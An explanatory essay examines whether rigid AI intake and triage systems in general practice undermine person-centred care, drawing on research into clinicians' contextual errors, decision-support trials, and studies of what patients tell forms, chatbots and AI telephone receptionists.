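# Whether rigid AI intake undermines person-centred care

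## What AI intake is and what person-centred care asks for

AI intake is the use of software to collect a patient's reason for contact and medical history before a clinician decides what to do. The same software often performs triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs attention and from whom. Nearly all general practices in England now take requests through online forms, and hundreds of millions of people worldwide ask a chatbot health questions each week. In person-centred care, clinicians plan care around a patient's circumstances, history, values and goals as well as the disease. The worry is that AI intake conflicts with this approach because fixed questions and early labels may leave out the patient's circumstances, and the clinician may then focus on the label instead of the person.

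An invented example shows what a fixed set of questions could miss. Anna is 61, lives in England and takes insulin for type 2 diabetes. She has felt exhausted for a month, so she fills in her general practice's online form. She picks "tiredness" from a list of main problems, then answers questions about how long it has lasted, how bad it is from one to ten, and whether she has chest pain, breathlessness or weight loss, none of which she has. There are no questions about her home life. Her husband had a stroke two months ago, and she gets up for him several times a night. She has been skipping her evening insulin because, if her blood sugar dropped while she slept, there would be nobody to help either of them.

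The software marks the request as routine and sends the practice a short summary: tiredness for four weeks, type 2 diabetes, on insulin, no warning signs. A doctor reads it, sees from a recent blood test that Anna's average blood sugar has risen, and increases her evening dose. That decision is reasonable given what the doctor knows, but it is the wrong plan for Anna. She will either keep skipping the dose, now a larger one, or take it and run the risk she was trying to avoid. A plan that fitted her would have dealt with her nights first, perhaps through a different insulin schedule and some help with her husband's care. Researchers call this a contextual error, a plan that is wrong for a patient because somebody overlooked a fact about her life.

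### What person-centred care demands of a first contact

The idea that Anna's doctor ought to know about her husband is much older than the software. Mitchell, Cribb and colleagues (2022), in *Vagueness and variety in person-centred care*, trace it to psychotherapy, and to a 1969 address in which the psychoanalyst Enid Balint urged British general practitioners (GPs) to understand an illness within the context of the whole person. Mead and Bower (2000), in *Patient-centredness*, reviewed the literature that had grown up since and found five dimensions in it. *Patient‐centred care is a way of doing things*, a later study of healthcare employees, explains them roughly like this:

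- biopsychosocial perspective: looking beyond the disease to the psychological and social side of the problem
- patient-as-person: understanding what the illness is like for this individual, given the life she leads
- sharing power and responsibility: a more equal relationship between doctor and patient
- therapeutic alliance: a professional relationship with empathy and unconditional positive regard
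- doctor-as-person: treating the doctor as one of two people in the relationship, with an influence on it

*An Integrative Model of Patient-Centeredness*, a systematic review of definitions, includes life history, family, employment, social support and money in the social side of care, as well as the wider context of culture and community.

Software cannot supply the therapeutic alliance or stand in for the doctor as a person, so the clinician must provide those two. The other three apply directly to intake. Mitchell and colleagues describe an order of work in which professionals first understand a patient's needs, values, circumstances and capacity, and only then assess which courses of action are clinically appropriate. An intake system that assigns an urgency level before anyone knows the patient's circumstances reverses that order. Sometimes it has to, because a person with a heart attack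 needs an ambulance whatever her values are, and somebody must rank the queue. Person-centred care can fairly require only that, at first contact, the patient has room to say what she thinks matters, her account reaches the clinician, and the early classification stays open to correction.

Person-centred care does not require patients to classify themselves. *Patient- or person-centred practice in medicine*, a review of the concepts, emphasises Mead and Bower's word "sharing", meaning that the clinician keeps both responsibility and decision-making power. Anna need not be the one who decides how urgent her case is, but she should be able to dispute the decision.

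Person-centred care has no agreed measure, which makes it harder to test whether rigid intake undermines it. Mitchell and colleagues think it should not have one, because what counts as person-centred differs between, say, dementia care and surgery. They also call the evidence linking person-centred care to outcomes decidedly mixed, with firmer support for gains in satisfaction and quality of life than for gains in clinical results. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence about a case like Anna's, since she might have rated the form highly. It is easier to test the narrower question of whether the facts that should have changed the plan reached the person who made it.

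### Intake, triage and decision support

Intake gathers information. *Mapping and Summarizing the Research on AI Systems*, a review of AI for history-taking and triage by Siira, Johansson and Nygren, defines medical history-taking as acquiring information from a patient on medical conditions and past treatment. By that definition, Anna's form left out very little, because her husband's stroke and his care are not part of her own conditions or treatment.

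Triage ranks requests by urgency, and navigation sends each request to the right service. Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation*, the protocol for an evaluation by the University of Oxford and the research institute RAND Europe. They point out that first contact in general practice is often less about diagnosis than about working out what kind of request has come in and who should deal with it.

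Clinical decision support gives a clinician information, alerts or recommendations during care. It differs from software that triages patients in who receives the output, and therefore who can catch a mistake. A doctor who sees "routine" beside Anna's name can open her record or ring her. If the software sends Anna straight to a pharmacy, a doctor may never see her request.

One product can do all of these jobs. The National Health Service (NHS) in England is introducing an AI triage tool in its national patient app, the NHS App. According to HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026), the tool questions the patient, sometimes asks for photographs, and writes a summary to help clinicians diagnose and prioritise patients.

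### Four designs

The simplest design is the fixed form, which asks everyone the same questions and leaves the decision to staff. These forms differ a good deal. *The Use of Online Consultation Systems and Patient Experience of Primary Care* (Ge and Clarke, 2024) compared two systems using 287,194 responses to England's 2022 GP patient survey. One had a short free-text box and a single workflow for staff, while the other had a longer mixed form that practices fitted into their work in various ways. Patients had about 20% lower odds of reporting a good overall experience where practices used the longer form heavily than where they used it lightly. With the short form, heavier use was associated with better experience. Because the workflows also differed and the survey covers a single point in time, the wording of the forms may explain only part of the difference.

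A question tree chooses each question based on the previous answer. NHS 111, the national telephone and online service for urgent problems, works this way, using a rule set called NHS Pathways. Every route through the tree is fixed in advance, and the same answers always lead to the same result. Shaw and colleagues note that when information is limited, such systems may send people to a higher level of care than they need as a precaution.

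A probabilistic symptom checker keeps a list of possible conditions and adjusts the probability of each one as answers come in. In the textbook version, which treats the answers as independent of one another once the condition is known, the calculation is

P(condition | answers) ∝ P(condition) × P(answer 1 | condition) × P(answer 2 | condition) × …

Suppose the software is comparing two explanations for Anna's symptoms, poorly controlled diabetes and an underactive thyroid. It starts with the two equally likely, and its tables list waking at night to urinate as four times as common with the diabetes. When Anna says she does wake at night to urinate, the odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, which makes the probability of diabetes 80%. Her husband's stroke has no entry in the tables, so it doesn't change the result. A better table of symptoms would not fix this, because the software outputs a list of conditions,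 usually with an urgency level, and cannot report that Anna skips her insulin because she is frightened of the night.

The newest design is a conversation with a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and can hold a dialogue and write summaries. The model bases each question on everything the patient has written so far. If Anna mentions that she is up at night with her husband, the next question can be about how she manages her own treatment, but whether it is depends on how the developer trained and instructed the model. The model can still leave the detail out of the summary.

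Real products often mix these methods. Siira and colleagues reviewed 86 studies and classed 68 of them as being about hybrid systems, which combine statistical methods with explicit rules.

### What "rigid" means

An intake system can be rigid in four ways. Its questions may be fixed, so nobody asks Anna about her home. Its answers may come from a closed set, so she has to settle for "tiredness"; Shaw and colleagues list drop-down menus that fit reality badly among the known problems of digital triage. The system may force every case into an output category, even when none fits. It may also give a patient who disagrees, or a clinician who wants to start again, no way to revise or bypass the result.

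| Design | Fixed questions | Closed answers | Forced category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed form | Yes | Varies, from tick boxes to free text | Often not; staff decide |
| Question tree | Yes, though each patient sees one branch | Mostly | Yes |
| Probabilistic symptom checker | Usually, from a fixed bank | Mostly | Usually |
| LLM conversation | No | No | Only if the developer imposes one |

The table omits whether patients can get past the intake result because that hardly depends on the design. A clinic can make it possible by keeping a telephone line open or having someone read the requests. An LLM conversation that must end in one of five labels, with no human involved, may serve Anna worse than a plain form with an empty box and a receptionist who rings back.

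Fixed questions can be useful. A fixed question about chest pain is asked every time, however busy the day, and Shaw and colleagues list more consistent triage across clinicians and places among the potential benefits of AI. A form could also ask everyone whether anything at home makes it hard to take their medicines, and that fixed question might well have revealed Anna's problem.

### Where patients meet these systems in late 2026

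The largest consumer tool is ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people a week ask it health-related questions. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* gives the January figure as 230 million. In July 2026 OpenAI began offering adults in the United States Health in ChatGPT, also known as ChatGPT Health, which can draw on their medical records and Apple Health data if they connect them. OpenAI's executives say that ChatGPT is not for diagnosis or treatment, and people can use it without involving a clinic. Still, a person who asks it whether a symptom can wait until Monday is using it for triage, whatever its accuracy. Among early testers, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside the space OpenAI had built for them, often while people were doing something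 else, such as planning meals. People naturally mention their circumstances in such conversations, which they seldom do on a form.

Online forms are now routine in English general practice. Digital Health's *Online GP consultation submissions rise to 6.5m a month* (2025) reported that since 1 October 2025 every practice has had to keep its online system open throughout core hours. NHS England's *Submissions via Online Consultation Systems in General Practice, July 2026* (2026) counts 9.5 million submissions in that month, 6.1 million of them clinical, and 5,999 of the 6,116 participating practices received at least one. Three suppliers sent only partial data, so the true total is higher. The September 2025 figure was 6.5 million, but the set of suppliers providing data has changed since then, so some of the rise may come from better counting.

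Many of these requests would first go through the AI tool in the NHS App. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* sets out a plan to extend the tool to more than 200,000 patients within twelve months of the July 2026 announcement and to all users of the app by April 2028. The tool adapts its questions to the patient's answers. It then either gives clinicians the information they need to set priorities or directs the patient to a GP appointment, a pharmacy, an emergency department, a community service or self-care advice. Patients can still contact their practice in the traditional ways. In late July, NHS England's *NHS App Roadmap* listed trials across London as current work.

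The evidence behind the plan is thin so far. The first trial took place at one Sussex practice with 23,000 patients. NHS England reports that 29% fewer people queued on the phone there and that patient satisfaction held steady. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* noted that NHS England had not published how many patients used the tool, or whether demand had moved from the telephone to the app. Pulse also cited a survey by the Health Foundation, a think tank, in which 49% of respondents were willing to use it.

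It is also not quite clear who checks the result. HTN describes a clinician reviewing each summary before the practice contacts the patient, whereas NHS England's wording allows the tool to direct some patients itself. This may be the most important detail of the design for someone like Anna, because a clinician who reads her request has a chance to ask a further question. Shaw and colleagues, whose evaluation covers the plans for the app, expect to finish by the end of January 2027.

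### The worry as a causal chain

Researchers can test this worry by studying each step separately. The patient may leave out an important fact, or the software may discard it or give it too little weight. The clinician may then follow the software's label without asking further. To see what patients leave out, researchers can compare what patients tell a form with what they tell a person. To see what the software discards, they can add one fact to an otherwise identical case and check whether the output changes. To see whether clinicians follow the label, they can vary the label while keeping the case the same.

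The links also combine in a way that a little algebra makes plain. Let *a* be the chance that the patient leaves the fact out, and *b* the chance that the software drops it if she does report it. Let *c* be the chance that the clinician fails to recover a fact that never arrived, and *d* the chance that the clinician ignores one that did. The chance that the fact is missing from the care plan is then

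M = [a + (1 − a)b] × c + (1 − a)(1 − b) × d

With invented values of 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3, M comes to 60%. If better questions cut *a* from 0.5 to 0.2 and nothing else changes, M falls to 48%. If a confident label discourages the clinician from asking, *c* rises and cancels some or all of that gain.

Research has covered these quantities very unevenly. Of the 86 studies that Siira and colleagues found, only six tested a system in a relevant clinical setting, and only one looked at patients' views. Their search ended in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so it could not include studies of the LLM tools patients use now. In 2026, Shaw and colleagues still described the evidence on AI triage at first contact as limited.

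A high value of M would show that intake software undermines person-centred care only if it were higher than the rate at which clinicians miss the same kind of fact when they take the history themselves. Doctors were overlooking husbands like Anna's long before intake forms were introduced.

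## How often clinicians miss patient context, and whether prompts help

Most of the evidence on how often doctors overlook a patient's circumstances comes from one research group, led by Saul Weiner at the University of Illinois Chicago. The group began sending actors into clinics in 2007, and the clinicians it studied worked without AI intake.

### From red flag to care plan

The group divides the work of fitting care to a patient's life into four steps. For example, a man with diabetes injects his own insulin, and his blood sugar has recently risen. His doctor first has to recognise the rise as a contextual red flag, a clue that something in his life may be interfering with his care. She then asks him about it, which the researchers call probing. He tells her that his eyesight has deteriorated and he can no longer read the small numbers on the syringe, which is a contextual factor. Finally,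 she changes the plan, perhaps to prefilled syringes or an insulin pen that is easier to read. A doctor who doesn't ask will probably raise the dose, but he will still misread the syringe.

Failing eyesight may seem an odd example of context, since it is a medical problem. Weiner, Kelly and colleagues (2014), in *Content Coding for Contextualization of Care*, define context as everything relevant to care that is "expressed outside of the boundaries of a patient's skin". Poor sight and dementia count because they change what a patient can do. The definition covers ten domains:

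- access to care
- social support
- competing responsibilities
- financial situation
- relationship with clinicians
- skills and abilities
- emotional state
- cultural beliefs
- spiritual beliefs
- attitude towards illness

Anna's nights with her husband would come under competing responsibilities, and her fear of having nobody to help her under social support.

A red flag does not always mean the plan must change. A patient who remarks that life has been hard since he lost his job may have insurance through his wife, in which case the plan can stay as it is. The doctor still has to ask, and expressing sympathy does not replace asking. A doctor who replies "I'm sorry to hear that" scores well on the Roter Interaction Analysis System, a common method of rating how patient-centred a conversation is. When the group applied that method to 400 visits by actors, the scores did not correlate with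 whether the physician found the contextual factor and planned around it.

### What doctors miss

Weiner, Schwartz and Weaver (2010), in *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care*, sent actors posing as patients to 111 internal medicine physicians at 14 practices. The actors played four scenarios and gave one biomedical hint and one contextual hint in each. A man with worsening asthma might mention that his symptoms were worse after meals, which suggests acid reflux, and that things had been tough since he lost his job. Depending on the version of the scenario, the hints reflected a biomedical complication, a contextual one (such as being unable to afford his inhaler), both or neither.

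The physicians followed up 63% of the biomedical hints and 51% of the contextual ones. Their plans were error-free in 73% of visits with no complication, 38% with a biomedical complication, 22% with a contextual one and 9% with both. Context can't account for every failure in the visits with only a contextual complication, because more than a quarter of plans had errors even without any complication, but the drop from 73% to 22% is still large. We can infer little about ordinary practice from that drop, since the researchers had built an opportunity for error into every visit.

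The physicians knew how to plan care for these patients, but in the clinic they often never learned of the relevant contextual factor. *Integrating Contextual Factors into Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Contextual Error* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team had refined the cases until doctors who read them on paper, with the factor spelled out, seldom got the plan wrong. In one case, an actor played a 73-year-old man who was losing weight and gave four clues that he was homeless and short of food. Physicians who picked up the clues referred him to social services and meal programmes. Those who missed them typically ordered a CT scan, a colonoscopy and a chest X-ray to look for cancer.

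To find out how often this happens with real patients, the group asked patients to carry hidden audio recorders into their appointments. A coder first searches the medical record for red flags that meet fixed criteria, such as two missed appointments in four months. If there are none, a colleague listens to the recording for one. Two more coders, working separately, each write down the question a clinician should ask about the red flag, listen for anything close to it, and note whether a contextual factor emerges. If one does, the coder writes a plan to address it and compares it with the clinician's plan. Weiner and colleagues found that the two coders agreed 88% of the time on whether the clinician had asked, 94% on whether a factor had emerged and 85% on whether the clinician's plan addressed it.

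In *Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes* (2013), Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues used this method on 601 visits to trainee doctors at two US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. The coders found 548 red flags, and the trainees asked about 32% of them. They asked about 44% of those involving poorly controlled diabetes but only 17% of those involving missed appointments. The visits revealed 208 contextual factors, and the trainees' care plans addressed 59% of them. Weiner estimates that contextual errors occur in about 15% of medical encounters overall.

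Doctors probably miss context more often than these rates suggest. If a doctor never asks and the patient never volunteers the reason, the coders have no factor to record and don't count the visit as an error. A larger VA study, *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020), allows a rough correction. It covered 4,496 recorded visits to 666 clinicians at six medical centres. The clinicians asked about 3,768 of 6,860 red flags, and asking revealed a contextual factor 57% of the time. Patients volunteered another 821 factors. If factors were just as common behind the 3,092 red flags that clinicians didn't ask about, roughly 950 of them never surfaced.

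Clinicians' plans addressed 2,120 of the 2,985 factors that surfaced, or 71%. Adding the 950 hidden ones lowers the figure to about 54%. That is probably too low, because clinicians are more likely to ask when they already suspect something. So M, the chance that a relevant fact is missing from the care plan, was probably between 30% and 45% in these clinics, which used no intake software. The patients were mostly older men, and M could well differ elsewhere.

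The rate of missed context may be much higher in some places. In *Covert audio recording of the clinical encounter to identify learning needs* (Salehi, Schwartz and Weiner, 2026), trainee paediatricians in Chicago asked about six of 50 red flags. Eight contextual factors emerged, four of them because a parent volunteered the information, and the trainees adapted the plan for two. The recordings covered only 11 trainees, too few to support a general rate.

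Salehi and colleagues also report that clinicians do not always use their skills when they believe nobody is watching. In the group's earlier work, trainees who had taken a course on patient context did better than untrained colleagues when they knew they were seeing an actor, but not when real patients secretly recorded them. Comparing software with doctors who know they are being observed may therefore set the human baseline too high.

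### Feedback after the visit

Patients appear to do better when clinicians take their context into account. In the 2013 study, the researchers followed each red flag for up to nine months to see whether it improved, for example if blood pressure fell or the patient kept the next appointment. The red flag improved after 71% of the plans that addressed the contextual factor and 46% of those that did not. In the 2020 study, the figures were 73% and 46%.

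The 2020 study mainly tested whether feedback would help. Clinicians received regular summaries of recorded visits, with names removed, and discussed them at staff meetings. A more intensive version also involved nurses and pharmacists and reported what had happened to the patients. Four of the six centres started feedback at different times, in random order, so that the researchers could separate its effect from any general trend. The other two had used the programme before and could not be randomised.

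Clinicians addressed 413 of 618 contextual factors (67%) before feedback and 1,707 of 2,367 (72%) afterwards, a modest gain that still left 28% unaddressed. Weiner and colleagues report that the share of patients admitted to hospital fell from 19.0% to 16.5% under the intensive version, while emergency department visits did not change. They estimate savings of $25.2 million against a programme cost of $337,242. The savings estimate deserves some caution because it covers all of the participating clinicians' patients, most of whom were never recorded, and something else might have reduced admissions at the same time.

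### Prompts before the visit

Feedback reaches clinicians weeks after the patient has gone home, but a questionnaire can give them the same kind of information before they make a plan, much as intake software does.

The group's first randomised test of this idea, *Alerting Doctors About Patient Life Challenges* (Weaver, Binns-Calvey and colleagues, 2019), assigned 272 veterans either to answer six questions on a tablet or to watch health education videos. The questions covered topics such as trouble keeping appointments or taking medicines, and a "yes" opened a list of possible reasons. Patients who answered the questions then gave their doctor or nurse practitioner a one-page printout. The odds that the clinician asked about a red flag were 54% higher with the printout, but contextual plans were no more common. Many clinicians did not seem to look at the page. Halfway through the trial,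 the researchers began telling patients to say aloud what they had ticked, but this made no difference.

The tablet questionnaire brought out some problems that patients seldom mentioned in conversation. Of the 136 patients who completed it, 32 reported repeated emergency visits, whereas only one of the 136 in the comparison group mentioned them to the clinician. The reverse was true for trouble with medicines, with 14 reports on the tablet and 41 in conversation. Weaver and colleagues disclose that Weiner and Schwartz co-founded an organisation that helps medical practices improve in this area, which matters because one group produces most of the evidence.

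The researchers' next trial, reported in *Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022), used prompts built into the electronic medical record. They recruited 39 clinicians at two academic health centres in Chicago and randomised 452 visits, 177 to prompts and 275 to usual care. Before every visit the patient answered seven questions about difficulties with care, again with a list of reasons behind each "yes". In the prompted group, the answers appeared in a box in the clinician's notes. The software added red flags from the record, such as missed appointments or worsening diabetes, and could interrupt a clinician who seemed to be making a mistake. If a patient had reported being unable to afford an inhaler and the doctor tried to prescribe another drug, the doctor would see an alert about the cost problem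 and choose whether to go ahead.

| | Usual care | With prompts | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician asked about the red flag | 271 of 540 (50.2%) | 215 of 362 (59.4%) | 2.12 (1.14 to 3.93) |
| Plan addressed the contextual factor | 255 of 509 (50.1%) | 221 of 383 (57.7%) | 2.67 (1.32 to 5.41) |
| Red flag improved at follow-up (primary outcome) | 247 of 509 (48.5%) | 163 of 383 (42.6%) | 0.96 (0.57 to 1.63) |

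An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. The adjusted ratios come from models that account for differences between clinicians and patients, and the percentages better show the practical size of the change. The prompts made clinicians more likely to ask about context and plan around it, but patients' problems did not improve more often.

The effect of prompts on how often clinicians asked about red flags varied with the type of red flag. For chronic conditions that had slipped out of control, like Anna's diabetes, clinicians asked about 61% without prompts and 84% with them. For missed appointments and tests, the figures were 41% and 39%. These subgroups are small, so the differences between them may be partly due to chance.

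Spoken information had more influence than written information. Clinicians were far less likely to ask about a red flag that a patient had ticked on the questionnaire than about one the patient raised aloud (adjusted odds ratio 0.15). *On paper it was a surgical success*, a 2026 interview study of specialists in the Netherlands, found a similar pattern. In 72% of the cases where the specialists remembered adapting care to a patient's life, at least one clue had come from something said in conversation.

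### Why better plans did not produce better outcomes

Across both groups in the 2022 trial, red flags improved more often when the plan addressed the contextual factor (adjusted odds ratio 2.13). The prompts led to more such plans, so it seems odd that they did not improve outcomes.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. In the 2013 and 2020 studies, improvement was about 25 percentage points more common after contextual plans than after other plans. The prompts increased the share of contextual plans by 7.6 points. Even if contextual planning caused the whole of the 25-point difference, the expected gain would be

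0.076 × 25 ≈ 2 percentage points.

With 892 contextual factors in the trial, chance alone could shift the difference between the groups by six or seven points in either direction. The researchers planned the trial to detect a rise in contextual planning from 50% to 75%, and it was much too small to detect a two-point change in outcomes.

The 25-point difference probably overstates the benefit as well. Nobody randomised patients to receive a contextual plan, and problems that are easy to solve are more likely both to get a plan and to improve. For example, a clinician can correct a misunderstanding about an inhaler in a few minutes, while a patient with no transport may need help that the clinic can't offer.

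None of this explains why the raw rate of improvement was lower with prompts, at 42.6% against 48.5%, though that gap is within the range of chance. In their final report, the researchers trace it to the contextual plans, which led to improvement less often in the prompted group than in the usual-care group. Weiner and colleagues do not establish why. Perhaps a doctor who works out for herself that a patient can't afford his medicine does more about it than one responding to an alert. The prompts may also have brought up harder problems.

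The adjusted odds ratio of 0.96 shows only that the prompts had no detectable effect on patients other than by changing the plan. The model held constant whether the plan had addressed the contextual factor, so the ratio leaves out the way the prompts were supposed to help. The raw percentages are a better, if imprecise, guide to the prompts' total effect.

Randomisation supports the conclusion that the prompts changed what clinicians did, but the trial can't show which part of the package was responsible, because the questionnaire answers and the record alerts arrived together. Patients in both groups filled in the questionnaire, so the trial tested the effect of passing the answers on to the clinician, not of asking the questions. Answering them may have led some usual-care patients to raise their problems unprompted, in which case the trial understates the benefit. On the other hand, research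 staff helped 95% of patients complete the questionnaire, which a busy clinic could not do, and clinicians knew when they were receiving prompts and may have tried harder.

A parallel study with actors found a similar effect on planning, although the Covid-19 pandemic stopped it after 41 of 80 planned visits. Clinicians with prompts asked no more questions than the others, but their plans took more of the contextual factors into account (odds ratio 2.4), presumably because they already knew the factors from the alerts. The prompts brought no consistent saving in unnecessary care.

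### What a fixed questionnaire can do

The questions and answers in the 2022 questionnaire were as rigid as those in Anna's form. Passing the answers to clinicians still helped them attend to patients' lives, because the questions were about those lives. One was about difficulty taking medicines as instructed, so Anna's doctor might have seen an alert when trying to increase her insulin.

A questionnaire can't ask about everything. Schuler, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Context factors in clinical decision-making*, extracted 946 context factors from 84 studies, covering doctors and institutions as well as patients. The 2022 questionnaire kept the task manageable by asking first about difficulties with care, then asking for reasons only when a patient reported a difficulty. It would still have been likely to miss a reason that wasn't on its lists, and fear of low blood sugar at night with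 a disabled husband in the house could easily be absent from them.

In the prompted group, 42% of the factors that the coders counted had no effect on the plan, even though every one had either appeared on the clinician's screen or come up during the visit. That percentage corresponds to *d* in the earlier formula, the chance that a clinician ignores a fact that did arrive. The worked example used an invented value of 30% for *d*. If *d* is about 42%, then even an intake system that captured every relevant fact and passed it on would leave M at about 42%.

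## What patients tell an intake system and how it routes them

A patient has to report a fact before software can drop it or a clinician can ignore it. In the formula, *a* is the chance that she doesn't report it. This chance depends partly on what the form asks. Patients also seem to write less when they think a machine will read their words, many don't know which details matter, and some give up before reporting anything.

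### Writing for a machine

The psychologist Moritz Reis and colleagues tested whether people describe symptoms less well to software than to a doctor. According to the University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026), they asked 500 people to write reports about two simulated complaints, an unusual headache and a flu-like illness, and led them to believe that either an AI chatbot or a human doctor would read the reports. The researchers wanted to know how useful each report would be for deciding how urgently the writer needed care.

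Reports written for the chatbot were measurably less suitable for triage than those written for the doctor. They were also shorter, averaging 228.7 characters against 255.6. That difference of about 27 characters, or a tenth, is small but enough to hold a detail such as "my husband had a stroke". The university gives no figure for the drop in quality, so it is hard to say how often it would change a triage decision.

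The experiment doesn't show that people cut details of that kind. Participants imagining a headache had few details of home life to report, and the researchers were interested in urgency, not in a care plan. The participants also had nothing at stake, whereas a person frightened by a real headache may write everything down regardless of who or what reads it. But the effect also appeared among participants who had the symptoms at the time, so its direction probably carries over to real patients. Its size may differ, especially where the software asks follow-up questions and recovers some of what the first message omitted.

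The difference came from what people believed about the reader. The researchers think a likely reason is "uniqueness neglect", the expectation that AI will match people to standard patterns and miss what is particular about them. If they are right, the worry about rigid intake is partly self-fulfilling, because patients who expect software to ignore their circumstances won't mention them. The researchers suggest showing patients an example of a good description and having the software ask for missing details. Telling patients when a member of staff will read their request might also help.

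### What people leave out of a conversation

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) reports a trial of whether a chatbot helps people decide what to do about a medical problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing an illness, some facts about the person's life and a medical history. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

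The researchers then randomised 1,298 adults in the UK to get help from one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or from whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant played the patient in one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind that choice.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the comparison group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The models alone identified the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants who used them identified it in fewer than 44.2% of cases, no better than the comparison group. People in every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

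The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of their conversations with participants, down from 95% of cases when researchers gave them the whole scenario and asked directly for conditions. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition half as often as the conversations did. Only the first drop concerns intake, and omitted facts don't account for all of it, because the models sometimes misread what people wrote and participants did not always ask for conditions.

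The researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see what participants had left out. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Participants added symptoms later in seven of those conversations, sometimes because the model asked, but added nothing more in the other nine. With only 30 transcripts, the true share of conversations like these nine could be anywhere between about 15% and 50%.

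One participant seems to have withheld details on purpose to test the model. The rest probably left symptoms out because they didn't know which ones mattered, even though the scenario gave them the facts. Doctors avoid this problem by interviewing the patient. Anna has no scenario to copy from, and would have to guess that she should mention her insulin when asked about tiredness.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are now more than two years old. Current models have more medical knowledge, and developers can train them to prompt patients for missing details, which might recover far more than seven of 16 incomplete accounts. The researchers were unsure whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap between what a model can do alone and what people can do with its help.

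Tests with simulated patients are unlikely to settle that. When the researchers had a second LLM play the patient, it chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both higher than the rates for human participants. Its scores in a scenario poorly predicted how well people did in the same scenario. A developer who tests an intake model only on simulated patients will learn little about *a*.

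### Forms, scripts and empty spaces

*Experiences with online consultation systems in primary care* (Casey, Shaw and Swinglehurst, 2017) describes an early English system, referred to as Tele-Doc, that at first offered separate questionnaires for particular conditions. Some patients whose problem didn't fit any of these opened a questionnaire for a condition they didn't have and typed in their own problem. The developers then added a general template for symptoms with no obvious label, and one of them recalled that submissions doubled within a week. The evidence is slight, because Casey and colleagues interviewed only seven people, all of them developers or staff, but it suggests that many patients had stayed away because they couldn't name a condition at the start, or didn't want to.

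*Unintended consequences of online consultations* (Turner, Morris and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 19 patients and 18 staff at practices in the south-west and north-west of England, held shortly before the pandemic. Some patients found structured questionnaires laborious or off-putting, particularly for a simple request. Others struggled with a free-text box because they didn't know who would read their message, and one woman spent a long time wording hers for that reason.

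Patients also missed having the signs of understanding that people give in conversation. One said that a doctor's prompts and reminders, face to face, let you know that somebody has understood you. Written requests also gave patients fewer chances to mention something else in passing, and contextual facts often come out that way, as they did in the recorded VA visits.

Other patients found writing easier than speaking, and some felt they expressed themselves better that way. Patients and staff also thought online requests helped people who are deaf or have difficulty speaking, who can't leave home, or who look after someone else. Anna is a carer, and she can fill in a form at three in the morning when her husband has gone back to sleep. All 19 patients interviewed were White British and had managed to use an online system, so the interviews are a poor guide to the experience of people who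 speak little English or have not managed to use one.

A person reading from a script can be as rigid as a form. Sexton, Dale and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring two-step and one-step urgent care telephone triage*, interviewed 25 patients and carers about their experiences of telephone triage. In England, an NHS 111 adviser with no clinical training first works through the NHS Pathways questions, and a clinician may ring back later. In Northern Ireland, a clinician usually does the triage from the start. Callers described the English advisers as scripted and felt they could only answer yes or no. One man said it was like talking to a computer, with the adviser tapping the keys after each answer and then asking the next question. Callers who later spoke to a clinician had to tell their story again.

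The clinicians also used triage software, but callers found them more natural and empathetic. One man praised a nurse for leaving "the empty spaces that I could freely fill", because what people say in those spaces can hold the clue. Triage software evidently doesn't have to make a conversation rigid. The clinicians' training may have given them the confidence to depart from their questions. However, Sexton and colleagues interviewed only seven people in Northern Ireland, during the pandemic, when callers had other reasons to be frustrated.

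### Giving up on an AI receptionist

In August 2026 the press reported that patients in South Yorkshire were abandoning calls to Emma, an AI telephone receptionist made by QuantumLoopAI. *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor* (Landymore, 2026) quotes one patient who had complained to the local patient watchdog, Healthwatch Rotherham, that they could never get Emma to understand, hung up and didn't bother trying to book. *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), published later by the neighbouring watchdog Healthwatch Doncaster, gives a fuller account that draws on surgeries, staff and patients across the county.

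Emma answers at once and asks callers why they are ringing. They reply in their own words rather than choosing from a menu. After some further questions, the software sends the surgery a written request, which a member of staff reads before deciding what happens next. Patients told Healthwatch Doncaster that nobody had explained this to them, so they may have assumed that only a machine would deal with their request.

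This design is in principle more flexible than Anna's form, but the software often failed to recognise a Yorkshire accent, which was the most common complaint. One patient couldn't make her answers understood in four calls. When the software can't recognise a word, it prompts the caller to spell it, sometimes in the phonetic alphabet. Spelling helps prevent one drug being confused with another, but it is hardest for people with strong accents or names uncommon in English.

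The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea* describes a woman whose stroke left her with fragmented speech and only one usable hand. She relied on speakerphone, but the AI receptionist, Emma, asked her to stop using it. She moved to another practice, and her former one later withdrew the system.

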